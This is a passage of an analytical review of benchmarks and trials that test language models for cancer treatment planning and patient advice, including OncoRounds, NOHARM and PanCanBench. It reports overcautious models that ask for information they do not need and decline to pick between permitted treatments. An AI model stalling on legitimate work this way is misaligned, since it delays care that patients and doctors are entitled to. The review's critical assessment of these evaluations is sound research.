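Cautious models more often mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it. This happened in 9.1% of items for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 3.1% for Gemini 3.1. Typically, a model listed the right drug combination among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information instead of picking one.

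### Is the benchmark fair to decisive models?

The team reports that about 84% of the guideline items (1,337 of 1,586) reward stopping to ask for information. These include 920 items that the team elsewhere describes as choices between permitted treatments. The scores suggest that the answer key usually calls for a question on those items too. Qwen 3.6-Plus got about 420 of them (45.9%) fully right, yet the seven cautious models committed to an action on no more than 9% of items (fewer than 200).

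A model that always stopped would therefore choose the right kind of response five times out of six without any medical judgement. Caution did not help on the 246 items where the patient belongs in another section or pathway of the guideline. GPT-5.5 had the best scores of the nine models on both types (14.0% and 19.1%), while Qwen 3.6-Plus scored 0.0% and 2.7%. Needless questions would also delay treatment in a clinic.

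Even with this imbalance, recommending a drug without the result that determines whether it can work is still an error. But the imbalance makes the cautious models look better than they are. They nearly always stopped to ask for information, yet they got only 11% to 24% of the missing-information items fully right, so most of their failures probably came from asking for something that wasn't in the answer key.

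The marking is also strict. The program compares the model's recommended next step with the key by counting shared words, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. It also counts a "partial" verdict as a failure. All nine models received a "partial" verdict on 481 of the 845 unsolved items, and all nine were marked "incorrect" on only nine guideline items.

The team responds that the partial answers were poor, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1 on the unsolved items. Two oncologists also reviewed the program's marks for 225 replies, and 228 of their 245 usable judgements (93.1%) matched the program's. They agreed with all nine "incorrect" marks in the sample, which the team presents as evidence that the models really failed the unsolved items.

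But most of the unsolved items depend on partial verdicts, which the oncologists accepted less often. One accepted 97.3% of them and the other 91.0%, and when they objected, they thought the answer deserved full marks. Even a few such objections matter, because a correct answer from any of the nine models takes an item off the unsolved list. If each partial verdict has an independent 2.7% chance of being too strict, the chance that at least one of nine is too strict is 1 − 0.973⁹, or 22%. With a 9% chance for each, it is 57%. Applied to the 481 items, these chances would lower the unsolved share of the benchmark from 42% to between 28% and 37%. The real correction is probably smaller, because replies to these items scored so low for content and a mismatch in wording would often affect all nine models in the same way.

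The colorectal cases are the weakest part of the benchmark. The correct answer for each case is the treatment that the patient's doctors gave, and journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model can be marked wrong for recommending standard care. As with tumour-board concordance, a mismatch is not necessarily an error. In 66.3% of these cases, no model matched the doctors' treatment, whereas 35.7% of the guideline items went unsolved.

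Two other oncologists checked the answer key for 80 of the unsolved items, and both judged it wrong for only two. But colorectal cases make up a third of the unsolved items and only three of the 80 checked. The paper's list of contributions also shows that two authors did some of the clinical adjudication, so not all the checkers were outsiders. The guideline figure of 35.7% is more trustworthy than the overall 42.1%, but it is probably still somewhat too high.

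### Requesting one finding at a time

The guideline items test whether a model notices that information is missing, but they never supply the information it asks for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces OncoRounds, a test that does supply it. A haematologist wrote the 20 difficult cases, and seven other specialists reviewed them. Nearly all the cases involve blood cancers, many in patients who had relapsed.

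Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first tests on the ward, and the full pathology and genetic results. At every turn, the model either requests one finding or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the 32 models, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, 40.2%. On average, the models scored 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the alternatives. They also asked for less and less information as the cases went on.

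| Round | Requests per case | Available findings obtained | Diagnosis right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 48.7% | 34.3% | 17.0% |
| Ward | 4.2 | 56.7% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 6.7% |
| Full results | 1.8 | 25.7% | 41.6% | 46.8% | 11.6% |

The fall in the last round is the most worrying result, because the genetic findings available in that round often determine treatment for a blood cancer. Several models requested only one or two findings before choosing a plan.

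Models that obtained more of the available findings tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of knowledge. The correlation can't establish that, because stronger models may both ask better questions and use the answers better. Asking more often isn't enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 requests per round and scored 64.8%, while GLM 4.7 averaged 5.6 and scored 50.3%. A fairer test of the claim would give the same models all the findings at once and measure how much their scores rose.

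Some of the failed requests were sensible. Of all requests, 15.2% were for findings that existed but were not yet available. The test withholds the detailed treatment history until the last round to avoid giving away the diagnosis, although most patients would mention an earlier leukaemia on their first visit.

Braitsch and colleagues also report that models tended to keep their first diagnoses. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right at the end. But 156 of the 307 that were fully right at first also lost full marks, usually because the answer key had become more demanding. In one case, "acute leukaemia" with a recurrent blood clot in the lung earned full marks in the first round. By the third, the key required relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia with its current classification, plus the clot and right-sided heart failure. Gemini 3 Flash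 identified the relapse and the *FLT3*-ITD mutation and got half marks.

Other answers were plainly wrong. Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed a myelodysplastic syndrome in another patient, who had relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia. The two bone marrow diseases are related, but doctors may treat them differently.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 check the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full. It found faults in 89 of 1,008 cases (8.8%). The most common were stopping the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis too soon and holding on to a first impression. Invented findings were rare. The team excluded missed tests and wrong diagnoses from this count, so 8.8% is not the rate of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was also grading its own reasoning and that of competing models. It rated 91.1% of the reasoning as high quality, although the average score on the cases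 was only 56.3%.

Five copies of GPT-5 Mini marked the answers by majority vote. Their marks agreed well with those of the haematologist who wrote the cases (weighted kappa 0.804) but were slightly stricter. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the models tested. It came tenth overall but scored highest for treatment, so the markers may have favoured answers like their own. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear how far a score of 68% falls below a haematologist's.

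### Omissions and errors at each stage of care

Full written answers can leave something out or get something wrong. In their October 2026 study of upper throat cancer, Zhang and colleagues counted omissions and mistakes separately at 941 decision points, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment. Three radiation oncologists led the writing of 17,688 criteria, each specific to one patient at one moment. The table covers the criteria for the decision itself and pools the results of all 30 models.

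| Stage of care | Left out | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects during treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

When planning the first tests, models usually proposed a biopsy and scans but often forgot to screen for hepatitis B or to check the patient's hearing and teeth before treatment. A reader who checked only what these plans included would have found almost nothing wrong. Treatment plans could look reasonable but omit the chemotherapy that should accompany radiotherapy, or part of the area to be irradiated. Wu and colleagues likewise found in *First, do NOHARM* that most harmful errors were omissions.

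In staging, by contrast, the models nearly always gave an answer, but it was often wrong. They misjudged how far a tumour had grown into neighbouring structures, counted normal lymph nodes as cancerous, or combined correct findings into the wrong stage. A longer answer might include a hearing test that a shorter one left out, but it would not correct these staging errors.

The pooled figures include many small models, so they understate how well the best ones perform. GPT-5.1 left out only 1.9% of the required decisions about first tests and 0.8% of those about treatment, but its staging decisions were wrong on 29.4% of the criteria. The scoring takes off half a point for an error and nothing for an omission, which lowers staging scores in particular. Without that penalty, GPT-5.1's staging score of 54.2 would rise to roughly 69 at most, still far below its treatment score.

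High average safety scores were also misleading. One mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged 93.6 out of 100 on the safety criteria for treatment, but 36.2% of its treatment answers broke at least one of them. Because an answer earns credit for each criterion it meets, it can score well despite a single error that could injure a patient.

A language model marked the answers and agreed with three clinicians on 80.1% of the criteria they checked. The clinicians agreed with each other on 84.0%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their rates don't estimate how often models would err or injure patients in practice, because they deliberately included uncommon situations. The study also covers only one cancer, which has its own staging rules.

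### Broad questions and checklists

What a model leaves out depends partly on how the doctor words the question. Zhang and colleagues asked the models about each case in three ways. The standard question named the task, such as determining the stage. A broad version asked only for the patient's current status and the next step, and a detailed version listed what the answer should cover. The patient's records and the marking criteria were the same for all three.

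All 30 models got a lower decision score when the question was broad than when it named the task, with a median fall of 10.5 points. The effect was strongest for choosing the first tests, where 88% of answers scored lower. One of these answers left out a biopsy, a search for distant spread and routine blood tests, all of which the model had included when the question named the task.

These lower scores don't always mean worse advice. The criteria required the whole plan, but a doctor who asks for the next step may want only that. Still, a busy doctor who treats the reply to a short question as complete could miss a necessary test.

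The detailed question raised the decision score of 28 models, but the median gain was only 2.2 points. Answers from 28 of the 30 models became less faithful to the patient's records, and 19 models did worse on safety. One model, required to cover side effects in detail, reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the patient was still receiving it. A checklist can therefore lead a model to add unsupported findings or advice where it would otherwise have left something out.

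### Answers to patients' questions

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) collected 282 real, broad patient questions from the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US charity. One caller asked how doctors could confirm that a relative's cancer had reached the liver after a biopsy failed to show it. Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote 3,130 criteria for the answers, and GPT-5 used them to mark answers from 22 models. GPT-5's marks agreed with those of two of the doctors about as well as the two doctors' marks agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.528 against 0.518).

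The overall scores, which mainly measure completeness, ranged from 46.5% to 82.3%. Zhao and colleagues also split each answer into individual claims and checked them for factual errors. The share of answers with at least one error ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer answer covers more criteria but also contains more claims that can be wrong. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error. One of GPT-5's answers in the study contains 48 claims, and at the same rate its chance would be about 38% (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). Claude models had low overall scores because their answers were short.

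Under the criteria for the question about the liver, a serious error can have little effect on the score. An answer can earn up to 45 points, including ten for explaining that a biopsy is the best way to confirm that cancer has spread. It loses five for wrongly claiming that a scan alone is enough. An answer that met every other criterion but made that mistake would still score 89%.

The count of factual errors gives every error equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, a feature of stage IV. A patient who believed this might give up on treatment that could still offer a cure. The count also includes the claim that managing type 2 diabetes can reduce the risk of pancreatic cancer, which researchers haven't established but which would hardly hurt anyone.

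A claim counted as an error only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it wrong. Both were also among the models tested, so a mistake by either one went uncounted if that model judged it correct. This may have contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's low error rate, although GPT-4o had the same rate and was not a judge.

A manual check of 100 answers supports the method. According to the article's text, the two judges wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound answers and missed 3.2% of the faulty ones. The article's table swaps these figures, but the text is probably right. The table's labels would mean that 69 of the 100 answers contained errors, while the text implies about 31. The lower number is far more plausible because half of the answers came from GPT-5, one of the more accurate models, and half from Llama 3.1 8B.

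Searching the web didn't raise either model's average on the questions that called for references. GPT-5 went from 73.8% to 72.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.8% to 63.9%, and neither change was statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes dropped correct information once they could search. One model explained the phases of a clinical trial when it had no web access but left them out when it did.

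### Listing the side effects of radiotherapy

Omissions are easier to measure when the complete answer is a list. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to name the side effects that 21 fictional patients should know about. Doctors need such a list when they ask a patient to consent to treatment. The reference answers came from consent forms at two academic hospitals, and most patients had 20 to 30 relevant side effects.

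The team measured the models' precision and recall, first with no help and then with a specialist-compiled list of side effects to choose from. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Precision, no list | Recall, no list | Precision, with list | Recall, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
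| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Based on its unaided results, GPT-5.3 would list about 19 side effects for a patient with 25 relevant ones. Of those listed, 15 would be right, so the patient would not hear about ten relevant effects. Some of the weaker models listed effects that make no anatomical sense, such as bladder inflammation after radiotherapy to the breast.

Telling the models to name 20 to 30 side effects hardly changed recall. Precision fell for all seven models, by between 0.09 and 0.52, because most of the entries they added were wrong. The specialists' list worked much better. With it, GPT-5.3 would name about 24 effects for the same patient, 22 of them correct. Part of the gain in precision is automatic, since the list contains only known side effects of breast radiotherapy, but the models also missed fewer of the relevant ones.

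The five smaller models recalled long-term effects less often than short-term ones. GPT-5.3 and o4-mini did the reverse. GPT-5.3 recalled 79% of long-term effects and 69% of short-term ones, averaged across prompts. It was weakest on rare effects, recalling 57% of them compared with 82% of common ones. Many of the models missed pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

Seah and colleagues also changed one detail in each patient's record. The first version just mentioned "radiation", while the second added the type or the part of the body treated. They measured the overlap between a model's two lists as

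overlap = effects on both lists / effects on either list

GPT-5.3's overlap was 0.53. Two lists of 20 effects would score about the same if they shared 14 of the 26 distinct effects between them. Gemma 2 9B had the highest overlap, at 0.68, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.21.

Some of this change is appropriate. For example, radiotherapy to the lymph nodes makes lasting arm swelling more likely, so a model should be more likely to mention swelling when the treatment described includes the nodes. The overlap score can't distinguish appropriate changes from arbitrary ones, and a model that gave every patient the same short list would score a perfect 1. Gemma had the most stable lists of the seven models but the lowest recall without the specialists' list.

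## What evidence would show that a model is ready for clinical support?

A model is ready for a clinical task when doctors who use it for that task make fewer serious errors than doctors who don't. Neither examination scores nor tests of the model working alone can show this. Studies of doctors working with models are partly encouraging. Generalist doctors wrote better plans for difficult cases when they could consult GPT-5.4, but dermatology physicians often abandoned a right answer when a model gave a wrong one with a citation that seemed to support it.

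### What each use requires

A trainee who uses a model to revise for an examination runs little risk, because no patient is involved and the trainee can check the answer key. Accuracy on recent questions from the trainee's own country is good evidence that a model is suitable for this use. Specialists should also check a sample of the model's explanations, since trainees learn from those too.

A model used for literature search has to find current documents that support what it says about them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease and cites them in its answers. Doctors found at least one supporting citation for 80.2% of the questions, but judged only 60.6% of the individual citations supportive. ASCO offers its members a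 narrower tool, the Guidelines Assistant, which draws only on the society's own guidelines and takes the reader to the relevant passage. In The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*, ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, stresses that it is "not a clinical decision support tool".

A model's draft treatment plan is safe only if the oncologist notices its errors and omissions. The evidence for using models this way has to come from comparing oncologists who work with the drafts with a group who plan the same cases without them.

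Patients usually can't check the advice. They may also ask partial or unclear questions and get misleading answers, a risk that Miriam Koopman, an oncologist who helped write ESMO's guidance on language models, describes in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that in a physician-led study of 222 patient questions, four chatbots gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13%. The study rated the text of the answers, so a test of a tool for patients should also let patients ask in their own words and record what they then decide to do.

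A model that makes decisions unsupervised needs the strongest evidence, because nobody checks for errors before they affect the patient. Developers would need to test it on thousands of cases to show that severe errors are rare and that it reliably passes difficult patients to a doctor. Even then, they would need a monitored trial with real patients. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's review, according to The ASCO Post's *Introducing ASCO AI in Oncology*. Renewing a prescription is much simpler than choosing chemotherapy.

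### NOHARM

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to measure potential harm directly. They started from 4,356 requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details that could identify the patients. Specialists approved ten variations of each case that shouldn't change the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

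Eight language models then proposed actions a doctor might take for each patient, including harmful ones. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could severely harm the patient, and a 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action 9 or all three rated it 1.

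The model being tested writes a plan in its own words, and other language models grade the plan against a list of actions. Their grades agreed with physicians' grades (kappa 0.804) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.784).

The 2026 version of NOHARM covers 20 language models and four clinical tools. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that the worst system had the potential to cause severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. In the 2025 version, which tested 31 systems, the rate of potential severe harm was about 9% for the best system and about 22% for the worst.

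The study's design accounts for part of the large share of omissions. A plan can miss any of the necessary actions on a long list, and an action counts as omitted even if the plan implies it. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues also scored a program that picked actions at random, and omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, compared with 76.6% for the models. Models do tend to leave out important steps, but the raw percentage overstates this tendency.

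The team also scored a plan that did nothing except reassure the patient. This plan risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any model did. But o4-mini and GPT-4o mini made more severe errors in total, about 40 each across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for reassurance alone. The two measures can give different rankings because a model can make several severe errors in one case.

Examination scores predicted these results poorly. In the 2025 version, accuracy on MedQA, the set of licensing questions, correlated significantly with how well a model avoided actions of doubtful value, but not with the other two measures, safety and completeness. Safety correlated more strongly with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in safety unexplained.

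NOHARM covers ten medical specialties, including haematology but not oncology, though at least one of its allergy cases involves cancer. In that case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction five days after an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to dampen the reaction. A few such cases can't show how often a model would choose the wrong cancer treatment.

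### General models or clinical tools?

Several companies sell tools for clinicians that search medical sources before answering. A team at NYU Langone in New York compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The general-purpose models outperformed the clinical tools on all three of the study's tests.

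Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of simulated health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on the answers to these public questions, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that three doctors judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it.

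NOHARM's 2026 version gave the opposite ranking, with several clinical tools doing better than the leading general models on a score that weights errors by severity.

The two studies measured different things. MedQA tests whether a model chooses the right option, while NOHARM tests whether its plan includes each necessary step and avoids harmful ones. A tool that works from a guideline may be more likely to include the routine tests and follow-up that the guideline lists. Doctors who judge whole answers may also favour good writing. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks this helped the general models because they are more fluent.

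The choice of prompt can also favour either general models or clinical tools. Wu and colleagues found that general models scored best when told to be thorough, whereas many clinical tools did better without that instruction. The products tested may also have differed, because the NOHARM team could run its automated test only on tools whose makers gave it access.

Commercial interests complicate the dispute. OpenEvidence has called for the *Nature Medicine* article to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their work. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above the general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Two of NOHARM's senior authors disclose consulting for Google, whose models they tested.

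NOHARM's measure is more relevant to a treatment plan because it counts the steps that could injure a patient. For a quick factual question, the doctors' ratings of real queries may be more useful. Neither result establishes which kind of tool is safer for choosing cancer treatment.

### A randomised study of doctors with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model helps doctors with the same cases. They recruited 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The team varied the order and scored the doctors' plans the same way as the models', weighting severe errors most heavily.

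Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' scores. The study assigned access and compared whole groups, including physicians who didn't use the model, so the improvement can't be due to better doctors choosing to use AI.

However, many physicians hardly used the supplied assistant. They wrote 404 plans in the two conditions that allowed AI and sent the assistant at least one message for 222 of them, usually only one or two. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's own, so the two evidently missed different things.

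The study scored written plans for outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, and did not follow up any patients. Its scoring system also rewarded complete lists, which favors a model that produces them readily. The result is good evidence that a model can remind generalists of steps they would have missed, but weaker evidence that it can help oncologists, who already know the routine steps in their own field.

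### Do doctors catch the model's errors?

An average score can rise even if doctors accept some bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measured this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model weaker than the best available.

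With CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. That is a clear gain if all errors matter equally, but the study didn't rate the errors for harm. If the average new error did more than 4.8 times (110/23) as much harm as the average correction prevented, the doctors would have done better without CORA.

The citations affected whether the doctors took its advice.

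| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor took the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer from CORA seemed to have support, the doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The citations may not explain all of it, because a doctor who already doubted her answer might have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

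CORA alone did somewhat better than the doctors who used it. Based on the published figures, it was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the citations. Trials in general medicine show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2024 in which GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In another study, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when researchers deliberately gave them biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't fully prevent the drop in accuracy.

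The Mainz tumour board's 17 patients are far too few to show how often its members would accept a harmful suggestion, especially since they made their own decisions before seeing the models' advice. Deciding first is probably a sensible precaution, but the dermatology physicians also answered first and still gave up right answers.

A second model can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans and found that the result depended mostly on having a strong final reviewer. Reviewing a different model's plan improved the score by 2.6 points more than self-review did. Some combinations were no better than the best model alone, so a weaker model's review may make a plan worse.

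### Compared with unaided care

Unaided doctors also make serious errors, so a tool with known faults can still improve care. For the 2025 version of NOHARM, ten internists answered 30 of the cases using the internet and reference works but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 points higher than theirs, and the weakest model's was 19.2 points lower. The average model produced complete plans more often than the internists, by 15.6 points.

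These doctors were answering questions they would normally refer to a specialist. An oncologist who treats breast cancer every day would make fewer errors for a model to correct. The comparison is more favourable to the model for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist or never see one. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument from their do-nothing plan, but few patients would get no care at all without AI. The physicians in the randomised study who worked with ordinary references are a more realistic comparison.

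Newer models also generally make fewer errors, so a study of GPT-5.4 from April 2026 may well understate how much the models available that December could help. But an update can introduce new faults. In the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview asked for missing information much less often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hospitals therefore need to repeat at least the safety tests when a supplier changes the model.

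Waiting for perfect evidence also has drawbacks, and it wouldn't keep AI out of clinics. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians already use AI tools in their practice. Hudis compares the tools to driverless cars and considers it unrealistic to expect perfection when human drivers make mistakes. He expects a good doctor with a good tool to do better than the present standard of care. The NOHARM study supports that expectation for generalists' written plans, but Ghassemi sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

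### What ESMO and ASCO advise

*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), from a panel of 20 experts, distinguishes tools for patients, tools for health professionals and systems that run in the background of a hospital's records. Tools for patients should add to professional advice rather than replace it, and should be part of supervised care. The other two kinds need systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. ESMO warns against any unsupervised or unvalidated use.

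The ESMO guidance covers only systems that assist people under human oversight and leaves systems that act on their own to future guidance, according to The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice*. The panel met between November 2024 and February 2025, before GPT-5 was released and nearly a year before the Utah pilot began.

Under the principles that ASCO published in 2024 and updated in 2025, patients and clinicians should know when AI plays a part in care, institutions should set rules that protect clinicians' and patients' own judgement, and developers should take responsibility for their systems' decisions. Hudis nevertheless puts the final responsibility on clinicians, who must read the answers critically rather than accept them as fact. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the dermatology study gives a reason not to rely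 on it for safety, because the doctors in that study did read the sources, and part of the problem was that they misjudged them.

### What a useful evaluation would report

An evaluation of a model for treatment planning should report both the number of severe errors and the share of cases with at least one, because NOHARM's reassurance-only plan looks better or worse than some models depending on which measure is used. It should list omissions separately from wrong recommendations and describe the worst of each. It should also break down results by cancer and task, with the number of cases in each group, because a model that plans treatment well may still be poor at staging.

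Doctors should work through the same cases with and without the model, and the raters shouldn't know which plans were made with its help. The study should report how often the doctors followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice, as Chanda and colleagues did, and how long the doctors took. Severity ratings would show whether the errors the model introduced were worse than the ones it prevented.

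Readers also need to know who judged the harm and how far the judges agreed. Language models can judge harm cheaply, but they don't all apply the same standard. In Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's panel of five models, one scored harm from wrong or outdated information at only 0.4 times the panel's average. An evaluation report should name the exact model version, the prompt, the sources the model could search and who paid for the work. Some of the cases should stay private, as 70% of NOHARM's did, so that developers can't train on them.

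Such a study is feasible in oncology. Suppose 10% of oncologists' unaided plans for difficult cases contain a severe error, and a good tool would halve that rate. By the sample-size formula that Naqvi and colleagues give, a study with about 430 plans written with the tool and 430 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more plans if each oncologist wrote several, because one person's plans tend to be similar. NOHARM's randomised study collected 202 plans in each condition.
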